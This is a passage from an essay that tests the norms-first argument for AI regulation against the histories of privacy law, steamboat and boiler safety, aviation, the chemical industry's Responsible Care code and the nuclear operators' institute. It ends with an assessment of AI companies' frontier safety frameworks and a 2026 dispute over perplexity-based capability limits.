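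The officers said their job went well beyond obeying statutes. One said "the law in privacy will only get you so far". They asked what customers would expect a company to do with their data, and tried to make sure the question came up while engineers were still designing a product. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their own departments. The officers spent about half their time with people outside their companies, including regulators, campaigners and other privacy officers. They shared methods freely because a scandal at one company could hurt the whole industry.

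Vague law helped privacy officers inside their companies. When a statute lists the required steps, a chief executive can hand the list to a lawyer. Here the law had no such list, so executives relied on the officer's judgment. One officer's bosses asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to decide what that meant. Bamberger and Mulligan warn that a detailed law built around notice and consent could destroy this flexibility. Their warning is a serious argument for letting norms develop before legislators write detailed rules.

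It is a much weaker argument for having no law. When the officers explained why their companies had changed, they mentioned the press and campaigners, but they also named three legal pressures:

- the FTC's power to act against "unfair and deceptive" business practices;
- state laws, 45 of them by then, that required companies to tell people when their data had leaked;
- European limits on sending data to countries with weaker protection.

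The FTC's power made companies' voluntary promises nearly binding. A company that published a privacy policy and then broke it had deceived its customers, and the FTC could take it to court or make it sign an order with years of supervision. The first such case online, against the web-hosting company GeoCities, came in 1998. At first this gave companies a reason to promise little or publish no policy. The FTC later treated some practices as unfair even when a company had disclosed them in the small print, so privacy officers could no longer be sure that careful wording would protect their companies.

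So the American privacy profession also developed under binding law, although the law was broad and left the details to companies. This is close to the principles-first order that Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI. Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge two limits of their interviews. They chose leaders in the field, so the findings do not describe ordinary companies, and they studied how companies organise themselves, not how well those companies protect privacy.

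### When company routines become the legal standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave a reason to be wary of this kind of success. She studied American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without defining it closely. Employers did not know what would satisfy a court, so they wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another until most large employers had them. To tell fair employers from unfair ones, judges began to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence of fairness, often without asking whether it worked.

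Edelman argued that this is how organisations end up deciding the meaning of the laws that are supposed to control them. She and her colleagues read more than a thousand federal court opinions and found that judges deferred to employers' procedures more often over the decades. In 1998 the Supreme Court made part of this deference a legal rule. An employer can now defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it had a reasonable complaint procedure and that the employee unreasonably failed to use it.

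Edelman described the "managerialization" of law, in which managers dilute a legal ideal as they fit it into the business. Bamberger and Mulligan cite Edelman but are more hopeful about this process. They write of its "promise", because a privacy specialist who sits with the designers can object before the company has spent its money.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, looked at whether this happens. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman 2017) argues that chief privacy officers can set policy but cannot on their own make it part of a company's routine. The engineers and lawyers he interviewed often understood privacy much more narrowly than the officers did, for example as encrypting data or publishing a notice. His later article "Privacy Law's False Promise" applies Edelman's argument to privacy law. Privacy laws and FTC orders require "reasonable" measures or a "comprehensive" programme. Companies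 respond with policies, training courses, impact assessments and audit reports, and a new industry sells software for producing them. These documents then serve as proof of compliance, whether or not the company collects any less data.

Facebook shows how this can go wrong. A 2012 FTC order required the company to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. The assessment for 2015 to 2017 found its controls effective, even though Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. The FTC still fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the order. Regulators can therefore refuse to treat a company's routine as compliance, though in this case they did so only after a worldwide scandal.

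Early legislation does not avoid the problem. A 2009 review by the research institute RAND warned that the European Directive's detailed procedures could lead companies to produce "paper regulatory compliance" instead of good practice. Cookie banners are a familiar example. European law requires consent for most cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a visitor, but most visitors click the banner away without reading it.

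Edelman's argument matters for the norms-first view because legislators may copy routines that companies have spent years developing. A statute that codifies such a routine may make it legally sufficient even where it does little good. A vague early law carries the same risk less directly, because companies fill in its meaning afterwards. In both cases, much depends on whether the regulator has the staff and confidence to check what companies do as well as what they document.

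### Europe and the United States compared

Bamberger and Mulligan found that leading companies in Germany and the United States had ended up with similar privacy arrangements, with senior officers, access to the board and trained staff in many departments. French and Spanish companies had not. If the order of law and norms mattered most, German companies should instead have resembled the French and Spanish ones and differed from the American ones. The researchers attribute the difference between countries partly to how regulators behaved. Companies built up their own expertise where rules were open-ended and failures became public, but concentrated on paperwork where that was mainly what the regulator wanted.

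Each region also influenced the other. European limits on data transfers pushed American companies to act, and American-style breach notices strengthened the position of German privacy officers. One French officer learned about designing products with privacy in mind at a Brussels conference held by the American professional association. This makes it difficult to credit either region's results to its own choices alone.

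Compliance was patchy on both sides. European regulators brought their first significant enforcement actions only in the mid-2000s, more than thirty years after the first laws. Since 2018 they have been able to impose much larger fines, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company €1.2 billion. From 2000, American companies could promise to handle European data properly under Safe Harbor, a scheme run by the Commerce Department. According to Gellman and Dixon, three successive studies found that many companies in the scheme did not meet its requirements. The EU's highest court struck it down in 2015, mainly because of US government surveillance.

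It is much less clear whether European law reduced harm. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors, many of which track visitors, just after the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018, the number had recovered. King and Meinhardt describe most people's data privacy as somewhere between "suboptimal" and "dismal". They trace part of the problem to the fair information practices. The 1973 committee assumed that governments need records on their citizens and asked only that governments keep those records fairly. Later laws extended that assumption to companies, so a company can follow the principles and still collect enormous amounts of data.

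This complicates the argument that America's delay did harm. Online tracking spread while the FTC was giving the industry more time. EPIC found cookies on about a quarter of the 100 most visited sites in 1997, and on 86 of the 100 most popular shopping sites in 1999. Companies then built an advertising business around tracking, and that business became very hard to change. But tracking also spread in Europe, which had its Directive in those years. A statute like the one the FTC recommended in 2000 might only have brought Americans the consent banner sooner. An earlier law would probably have done more good if it had limited what companies could collect, but few people in Congress were proposing that.

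In the United States, general privacy laws eventually came from the states. California passed the first in 2018, after a property developer paid for a campaign to put the question to voters, and many other states followed. The rights these laws give people to see and delete their data come more from the fair information practices and European law than from any of the industry's programmes.

### The four questions for each side

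For Europe, the binding laws are those of the 1970s and their successors, the Directive and the GDPR.

1. Did norms exist before the law? Hardly, in the 1970s. Some professions had duties of confidentiality, but nobody had agreed on rules for computerised files. By the time of the GDPR there were decades of practice, most of it under earlier laws.
2. Were the norms settled? Not at first. Leading German companies later came to share a way of working, while companies in Spain and France did so much less.
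3. What brought the law about? Legislators feared what governments could do with computers, and in Sweden a dispute over the census gave them a push. The later laws were meant to even out national differences and strengthen enforcement.
4. Did the law work? Durability is excellent, because legislators kept revising the laws and the regulators survived each revision. Compliance was weak for decades, and the effect on harm is uncertain. The European laws are therefore good evidence that law can come first and last, but only moderate evidence against the necessity version.

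The United States has several laws to judge and no general one for business.

1. Did norms exist before the law? Written principles existed from 1973, but they came from a government committee, and most companies did not follow them.
2. Were the norms settled? No. In 2000 only a fifth of the busy sites that collected identifying information offered all four practices even in part. Privacy officers at leading companies later developed shared methods, with the FTC and the state breach laws behind them.
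3. What brought the law about? Watergate and the fear of government data banks led to the Privacy Act. The children's law followed a survey showing that self-regulation had failed. For business in general, Congress did not act on the FTC's request.
4. Did the law work? The Privacy Act and the children's law have both lasted. The children's law changed what sites ask of parents, although a child can get round it by typing in a false age. The FTC's general powers and the breach laws seem to have changed large companies the most, without prescribing in detail how a company should protect privacy.

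## Steam boilers, aviation, chemicals and nuclear power

Boiler explosions and plane crashes are easier to count than losses of privacy, so the older industries offer better evidence of whether a law reduced harm. Their histories fit the norms-first sequence less well than people often assume. Congress regulated steamboats before their builders and owners had agreed on safe practice. American engineers wrote their boiler code after a state had passed a boiler law, and partly because of that law. Aviation companies asked for regulation while almost no pilots were joining a voluntary scheme.

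The chemical and nuclear industries are more useful for testing whether companies follow rules they police themselves. Both were already subject to binding law when they set up their schemes. The nuclear scheme seems to have changed how its members ran their plants, while the chemical scheme did little to reduce pollution in its first years.

### Steamboats

On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded just after it left a landing in Cincinnati. Newspapers reported about 150 of the 260 to 280 people on board as dead or missing. Congress passed the first steamboat law that July.

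The law required federal district judges to appoint inspectors who understood steamboats but had no financial interest in making them. Few such people existed. The inspectors had to certify that boilers were safe and that boats carried suitable lifeboats, but the law defined neither "safe" nor "suitable", so standards varied from port to port and boilers kept exploding.

Much of the knowledge missing from this statute was already available, even though it looks like the premature law that supporters of putting norms first warn about. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, had spent several years experimenting on boilers with federal money. In 1836 it had reported to Congress and proposed a law with detailed technical requirements, most of which Congress left out.

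Many of those requirements returned after another disaster. On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing a rival boat. It had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much stricter law 33 days later. It specified which materials builders could use for boilers and how many lifeboats a passenger boat had to carry. Inspectors had to test each boiler by filling it with water at high pressure, and pilots and engineers needed licences for the first time.

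The historian John Burke counted markedly fewer deaths on steamboats in the eight years after the 1852 law than in the eight years before. Boat owners had not settled on these practices voluntarily, so the law is fairly strong evidence against the necessity version. The law's main weakness was local enforcement. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, exploded near Memphis, killing well over a thousand. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a single national service, whose work the Coast Guard now does.

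It took 33 years to get from the first law to a good system, which is slow. But the weak law of 1838 did not stop Congress from passing stronger ones later, contrary to the worry that early laws lock in mistakes.

### The boiler code

The steamboat laws did not cover factories, and on land insurers did much of the inspecting. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, examined the boilers it insured and could refuse to cover bad ones. From 1889 a manufacturers' association also tried to agree on uniform specifications, but it could not enforce them. Factory owners could usually still buy a cheap boiler and run it without insurance.

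On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Another boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Lynn the following year, and in 1907 the state passed a law creating a Board of Boiler Rules. The state's chief inspector led the board, and its other members represented boiler makers, users, insurers and operating engineers. Its rules on materials and construction had the force of law. Ohio passed a similar law in 1911.

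Manufacturers could now build a boiler that was legal in one state and illegal in the next. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee to write one code for the whole country. The committee drew on the Massachusetts and Ohio rules, sent out drafts and heard objections from manufacturers. The society approved the result in early 1915 as the code's 1914 edition. States and cities then adopted it one after another, and in 1919 the chief inspectors of several states set up a national board to apply it consistently.

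The boiler code is therefore good evidence that professional norms help lawmakers. After 1915, a state that wanted a boiler law could adopt a tested text instead of writing its own. But the first law came before the code and gave manufacturers a commercial reason to want a code. Without the Massachusetts and Ohio laws, the engineers might have had as little success with uniform rules as the manufacturers' association had.

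The arrangement also partly solves the problem of outdated statutes, since the society's committees still revise the code and legislators can adopt the newer edition. The drawback is that private volunteers in effect write law, and some of them work for companies that the law affects. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable for an abuse of this power. Two committee officers, one of them an executive at a leading maker of boiler safety devices, had helped produce a letter on the society's stationery that suggested a competitor's device was unsafe. The competitor lost sales and went out of business.

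Boiler explosions became rare in the following decades even though steam pressures rose. Better steel and the insurers' inspections contributed, but much of the decline was probably due to a uniform rule that inspectors could enforce on uninsured owners.

### What pilots did before the Air Commerce Act

Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent for voluntary practice becoming law. Some voluntary practice existed before Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, but few pilots took part.

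American aircraft insurers agreed in July 1921 to cover planes against risks such as fire, theft and collision only if Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a product-testing company, had registered them. UL also published the country's first rules for civilian aircraft and began to register pilots, according to its *Safety Takes Flight*. Insurers had previously relied on pilots' own statements about their experience, and many pilots had exaggerated their hours and left out their accidents. UL asked pilots for a flight history, a medical examination and the names of two people in the industry as references, and it wrote to both references.

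The scheme was sensible, but hardly anyone joined. By one estimate, the United States had 1,200 civil pilots in 1921. UL had registered 47 pilots by 1925, about 4 percent of that number, along with 44 planes. It certified only 11 planes as airworthy, and each had to pass a 17-page inspection and a test flight. A pilot who flew without insurance had little reason to apply.

The Post Office did better with its own pilots. Its Air Mail Service gave them medical examinations and overhauled engines on a schedule. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* records one fatal accident in about 2.5 million miles that year, more than 800,000 of them flown at night. This was good practice, but the service could enforce it by dismissing pilots who ignored it, which nobody could do to self-employed stunt flyers.

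Engineers had also produced a code, which a joint committee of the federal Bureau of Standards and the Society of Automotive Engineers finished in 1925 after five years of work. According to Time, its 52 pages covered the design, manufacture, testing and operation of aircraft, the qualifications of pilots, and traffic rules. The code gave officials something to work from, but it was only about a year old when Congress acted, and no one had yet shown that pilots would follow it.

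### Whether the industry asked for regulation

The aviation industry asked for federal law early. The Harvard Crimson's *National Aeronautical Association Has Many Objects* (October 1922) reported a talk by an industry speaker who wanted compulsory licences for pilots. He said that a licensing law in Massachusetts was already preventing accidents, and that avoidable ones would continue until the rules covered the whole country. He backed a federal bill that had passed the Senate.

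Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, remarked that aviation was the only industry that favoured its own regulation. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, treats this as hyperbole but agrees that aviation's supporters wanted federal rules. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (2012), industry leaders urged President Coolidge to sign the Air Commerce Act because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action.

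The companies reached this view partly through Hoover's influence. Lee describes how he pressed them to work out answers to their problems through trade associations, which would then help the government put those answers into effect. This resembles what supporters of putting norms first recommend, but the government was organising the industry at the same time as it was asking Congress for a law.

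Disputes about military aviation and federal power over flights within a single state caused much of the delay until 1926. The Coolidge Foundation sees the Air Mail Act of 1925 as decisive because it opened mail routes to private contractors and drew large investors into the business. Britain had required licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft since 1919. American legislators could probably have done the same several years sooner with the knowledge they had.

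The law also offered the companies more than safety rules. The U.S. Congress's *Air Commerce Act* (1926) made it the Secretary of Commerce's duty "to foster air commerce", including by encouraging airports and airways. The government would put up beacons and keep them lit at public expense. An industry that asks for rules and subsidies together may care more about the subsidies.

President Coolidge signed the Act on 20 May 1926, and the Commerce Department issued its first regulations on 31 December. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, they required licences for every aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce and for its pilot and mechanics, and each aircraft also needed an identification number. Anyone who failed to apply by the deadline could be fined $500. Congress had left the details to officials, who wrote workable rules in about seven months.

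Flying became far safer over the following decades, partly because aircraft and navigation improved. The duty to promote the industry proved to be a flaw. Critics complained for decades that it gave the regulator a conflict of interest, but Congress did not remove it from the FAA's mission until 1996.

The four questions give these answers for the three laws:

| | Steamboats, 1852 | Factory boilers, from 1907 | Aviation, 1926 |
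|---|---|---|---|
| Did norms exist before the law? | Hardly, though experiments had shown what to require | Yes, mainly among insurers and their customers | Yes, on paper and in a small voluntary register |
| Were the norms settled? | No | Not before the Massachusetts law, but largely by the time most states legislated | No |
| What brought the law about? | Disasters | Two factory explosions, then the manufacturers' wish for uniform rules | Requests from the industry, and the move to private air mail |
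| Did the law work? | Deaths fell, but compliance was uneven until the reform of 1871 | Well on compliance, harm and durability | Well on compliance and durability, and probably on harm |

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry was already falling, and it got worse after the leak. The share with a favourable view fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

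The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no target for pollution. A company had to show "ongoing reduction" of its waste but could choose how much to reduce and where, so using less office paper could have met the requirement. Each year the company graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled anyone for breaking the code, and antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish one another.

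In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

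Some listed chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical's emissions by how small a spill the government treats as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, with more weight on the larger ones.

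Firms that emitted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. From 1990 to 1996 members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. This difference was statistically significant, but not in a second analysis that compared each firm with itself over time. That analysis can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during those years, and few did. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the programme made its members worse, but it makes it unlikely that the programme improved them much.

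The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years. The fall sped up after 1990, but mostly among firms outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies that did not belong. They also concede that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied a longer period and also found that members of the programme did worse on pollution than similar non-members, but they found that membership reduced accidents at plants. This makes sense if companies follow a voluntary code more readily when it protects their own property and workers. Preventing explosions does that, whereas much of the harm from fumes falls on neighbours.

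The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply to the pollution findings, which was that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Those changes came after the period that King and Lenox studied. The reply suggests that the industry no longer considered self-grading sufficient, at least for security. An Australian study of the same programme, by Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified a collective action problem in which every company benefits from the industry's good name, including those that do nothing to earn it.

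### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, describes safety practice before the accident as appalling and credits the institute with much of the improvement afterwards. As the title suggests, an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

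The institute relies on peer inspection. Every couple of years, a team of its staff and experienced operators from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant, watching control-room crews and maintenance workers. The team reports its findings to the plant's managers, and the institute gives the plant a grade. The reports are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting. A chief executive whose plant does badly therefore has to face peers who could suffer from an accident there.

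Insurance also gives reactor owners a financial reason to cooperate. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, all owners must contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers, so each has good reason to want its competitors inspected. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" in *Why is INPO far more effective than …*, a blog polemic against the public regulator, and argues that it pushed the companies to create the institute. Devanney adds that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

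The public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can fine a plant or shut it down. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox cite two occasions on which the institute shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, and in one of them the commission ordered a shutdown. The commission's power mattered at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, where the institute had criticised managers for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company's top executives left the following year.

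The evidence for the institute's success is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American operator belongs, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the commission was also tightening its rules after Three Mile Island. The institute's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had been eating into the reactor's steel lid for years and was almost through it. Neither the institute's inspectors nor the commission's had noticed.

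Still, the nuclear and chemical schemes differed in ways that probably affected their results. Nuclear operators were few, and most were local monopolies with regulated prices, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a cheaper competitor. Chemical companies were numerous and competed directly. Nuclear operators also had knowledgeable inspectors and a regulator who could act on their findings.

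Both schemes began after binding law was in place, so neither shows norms preparing the way for a first law. Congress had required licences for commercial reactors since 1954, and chemical plants had been subject to federal pollution laws since the early 1970s. The emissions data that showed Responsible Care's weak results exist because Congress passed a disclosure law in 1986, two years after Bhopal.

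### When companies keep their promises

Two industries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which differences matter most. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) compares many companies under a single law, using records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency offers lower penalties to companies that look for, report and correct their own violations. The paper treats a facility's use of this offer as a commitment to police itself and examines whether its compliance improved.

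Facilities followed through on their commitments more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. These results are compatible because a company that expects regular inspections has a lasting reason to comply, whereas one that makes a promise under a specific threat may only want to end the threat. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

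Companies chose whether to make a commitment, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that chose to make one. But the results fit nuclear power and chemicals well. The nuclear commission keeps its own inspectors at every plant. Responsible Care attracted the dirtier firms in each line of business, and Short and Toffel found that facilities with bad records were the least likely to change.

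The study's relevance to the norms-first view is also limited, because the facilities were promising to obey a statute that already defined a violation. It provides little evidence about promises that go beyond the law, where a company also decides what counts as keeping its word.

Several of these conditions can be looked for among AI companies:

- outside inspectors with enough skill and access to check a company's safety work, which contracts and published audits may reveal;
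- a penalty for breaking a safety framework, such as the loss of insurance, customers or membership in an industry body;
- a public authority that can demand records or stop a release, and that learns what private inspectors have found;
- costs that competitors share after an accident, for instance through joint insurance;
- competition weak enough that a careful company can afford to delay a model;
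- commitments to a result that outsiders can check, as well as to a procedure;
- a record of keeping earlier promises, including any that the company made without a threat of legislation.

Most of these will show up in contracts, statutes and successive versions of company policies, but results are harder to measure. Chemical plants have to report their emissions every year, and reactor operators can count unplanned shutdowns even when there has been no meltdown. Frontier safety frameworks mostly cover risks of events that have never happened, so researchers would have to count lesser failures, such as stolen model files or releases that skipped a required test. They can count these only if companies disclose them or someone else discovers them.

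## Company safety frameworks: whether they amount to settled norms

AI companies' safety frameworks are not yet settled norms. The largest American developers agree in outline that they should test each new model for a few dangerous abilities and add safeguards if it has them. But they define those abilities differently, leave themselves a lot of discretion, and have kept promises that required little of them more reliably than ones that required a lot. It is also unclear whether the people who build the models hold these norms, or only the executives who employ them.

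### From a threshold to a release decision

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 illustrates how a framework works. The company's policy at the time had a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The wording comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

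Anthropic ran several tests to find out whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. One measured uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person can already do. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, and others also had a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The plans scored 25 percent on average in the internet-only group and 63 percent in the group with the model, about 2.5 times as high.

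The trial did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, because the groups were small and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. But Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule this out, so its policy required stronger safeguards. It added software that scans conversations for weapons-related content and blocks dangerous answers, and it better protected the model's weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Then it released the model. If the safeguards had not been ready, the policy would have required Anthropic to hold the model back or find an interim measure that protected the public equally well.

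Anthropic wrote the threshold, designed the test, judged the result and chose the safeguards. No outsider could overrule it at any step.

### How the frameworks spread

Governments asked for promises before any company had a safety framework. In July 2023, three years before the White House commitment of 2026, seven American companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies promised, among other things, to have both staff and outsiders look for dangerous flaws, to protect unreleased model weights, to reward people who report weaknesses, and to publish what their models can and cannot do.

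The commitments covered only models more powerful than existing ones, and the companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation addressed the same issues. So both sides presented them as a stage before law, which is the order the norms-first view recommends.

None of the eight promises mentioned capability thresholds. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework based on it that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed policies before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

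At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, who attended, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, all released around the time of the meeting. Several companies therefore seem to have written their frameworks to meet a deadline they had agreed with governments, although missing it carried no penalty.

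By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Nine of the twelve were American or American-owned, and the other three were G42, Naver of South Korea and Cohere of Canada. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published its *AI Safety Index*, which still found no framework at Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), or two other leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

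### What the companies agree on

METR compared the twelve frameworks of December 2025 and counted how many covered each of nine subjects.

| Subject | Frameworks that cover it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a model | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
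| When to halt deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| When to halt development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

This is substantial agreement for a practice that was two years old. The frameworks also tend to cover the same dangers, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. However, the three without capability thresholds don't specify the condition that would trigger an if-then commitment. Cohere's framework mostly covers more ordinary problems, such as malware and discriminatory output.

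The table shows which subjects companies cover, but not how much they commit to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the commitments in the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

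The low scores are partly due to the demanding standard, since those industries had decades to develop their practices. A better test of agreement is how close the median comes to 54 percent, the score a company would get by adopting the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. If the companies agreed on good practice, the median would be much closer. The gap is widest for governance, where the best practices would earn 75 percent and the median company earned 20 percent. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

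Experts agree with one another more than companies do. In 2023, before Anthropic published its framework, Jonas Schuett and several colleagues surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that leading developers might adopt. Ninety-eight percent agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and submit to third-party audits. The researchers had invited 92 experts, and those already worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. But Risto Uuk and colleagues also found broad support for outside audits and pre-release risk assessments when they surveyed 76 specialists in several fields about 27 measures in 2024.

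The surveys recorded what experts thought companies should do, which is different from what companies have accepted. Almost all respondents supported audits in 2023, but two years later Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight was largely absent from the frameworks. An audit costs money, may delay a release and lets outsiders see embarrassing things, so experts can endorse audits much more easily than companies can adopt them.

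### Whether two companies would judge the same model alike

A norm also has to be precise enough for practitioners to apply it to a concrete case. The thresholds for biological weapons are probably the best developed, and METR's comparison includes the wording of several.

| Company and threshold | Whom the model would have to help | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it |
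| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft, High | People with, for example, a science education | Develop and deliver a known threat |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Develop a biological weapon |

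Suppose a model could guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but could not help them spread it. The model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, which mentions only creating the threat. Anthropic and Microsoft also require help with using the weapon, so they could reasonably decide that the model had not crossed theirs. Google DeepMind's answer would depend on an estimate of expected harm, and two careful analysts could easily reach very different estimates.

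The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures how much it adds to a world without generative AI. A developer that compared its model with its rivals' existing models would find less uplift each year, even as all the models became more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warn that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

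In practice, the three leading companies reached similar conclusions in 2025. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution, and two months later OpenAI took the same approach, treating its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High level in biology. Google reported soon afterwards that one of its models might have reached an early warning level for the same kind of risk. Different wording may therefore matter less than the table suggests, at least when companies are willing to act before they are certain. But each company was judging its own model. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for misbehaviour that summer, but did not assess whether a model had crossed a threshold.

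Many frameworks let companies decide how to respond after a model has crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in provisions about major decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Words like "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable meaning, so two companies could follow identical policies and make opposite decisions.

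### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the two leading American developers disagreed publicly about how to measure capability. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits, and that none cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training.

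To calculate perplexity, a developer takes a text that the model has not seen and looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to each word fragment that came next. The loss *L* is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all *N* fragments:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^L

Better prediction means a lower loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct fragment of text rose from about 37 to 47 percent. Small changes in the loss can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do.

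In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, supported limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They wanted proof of sufficient safeguards before developers passed each limit. A short commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

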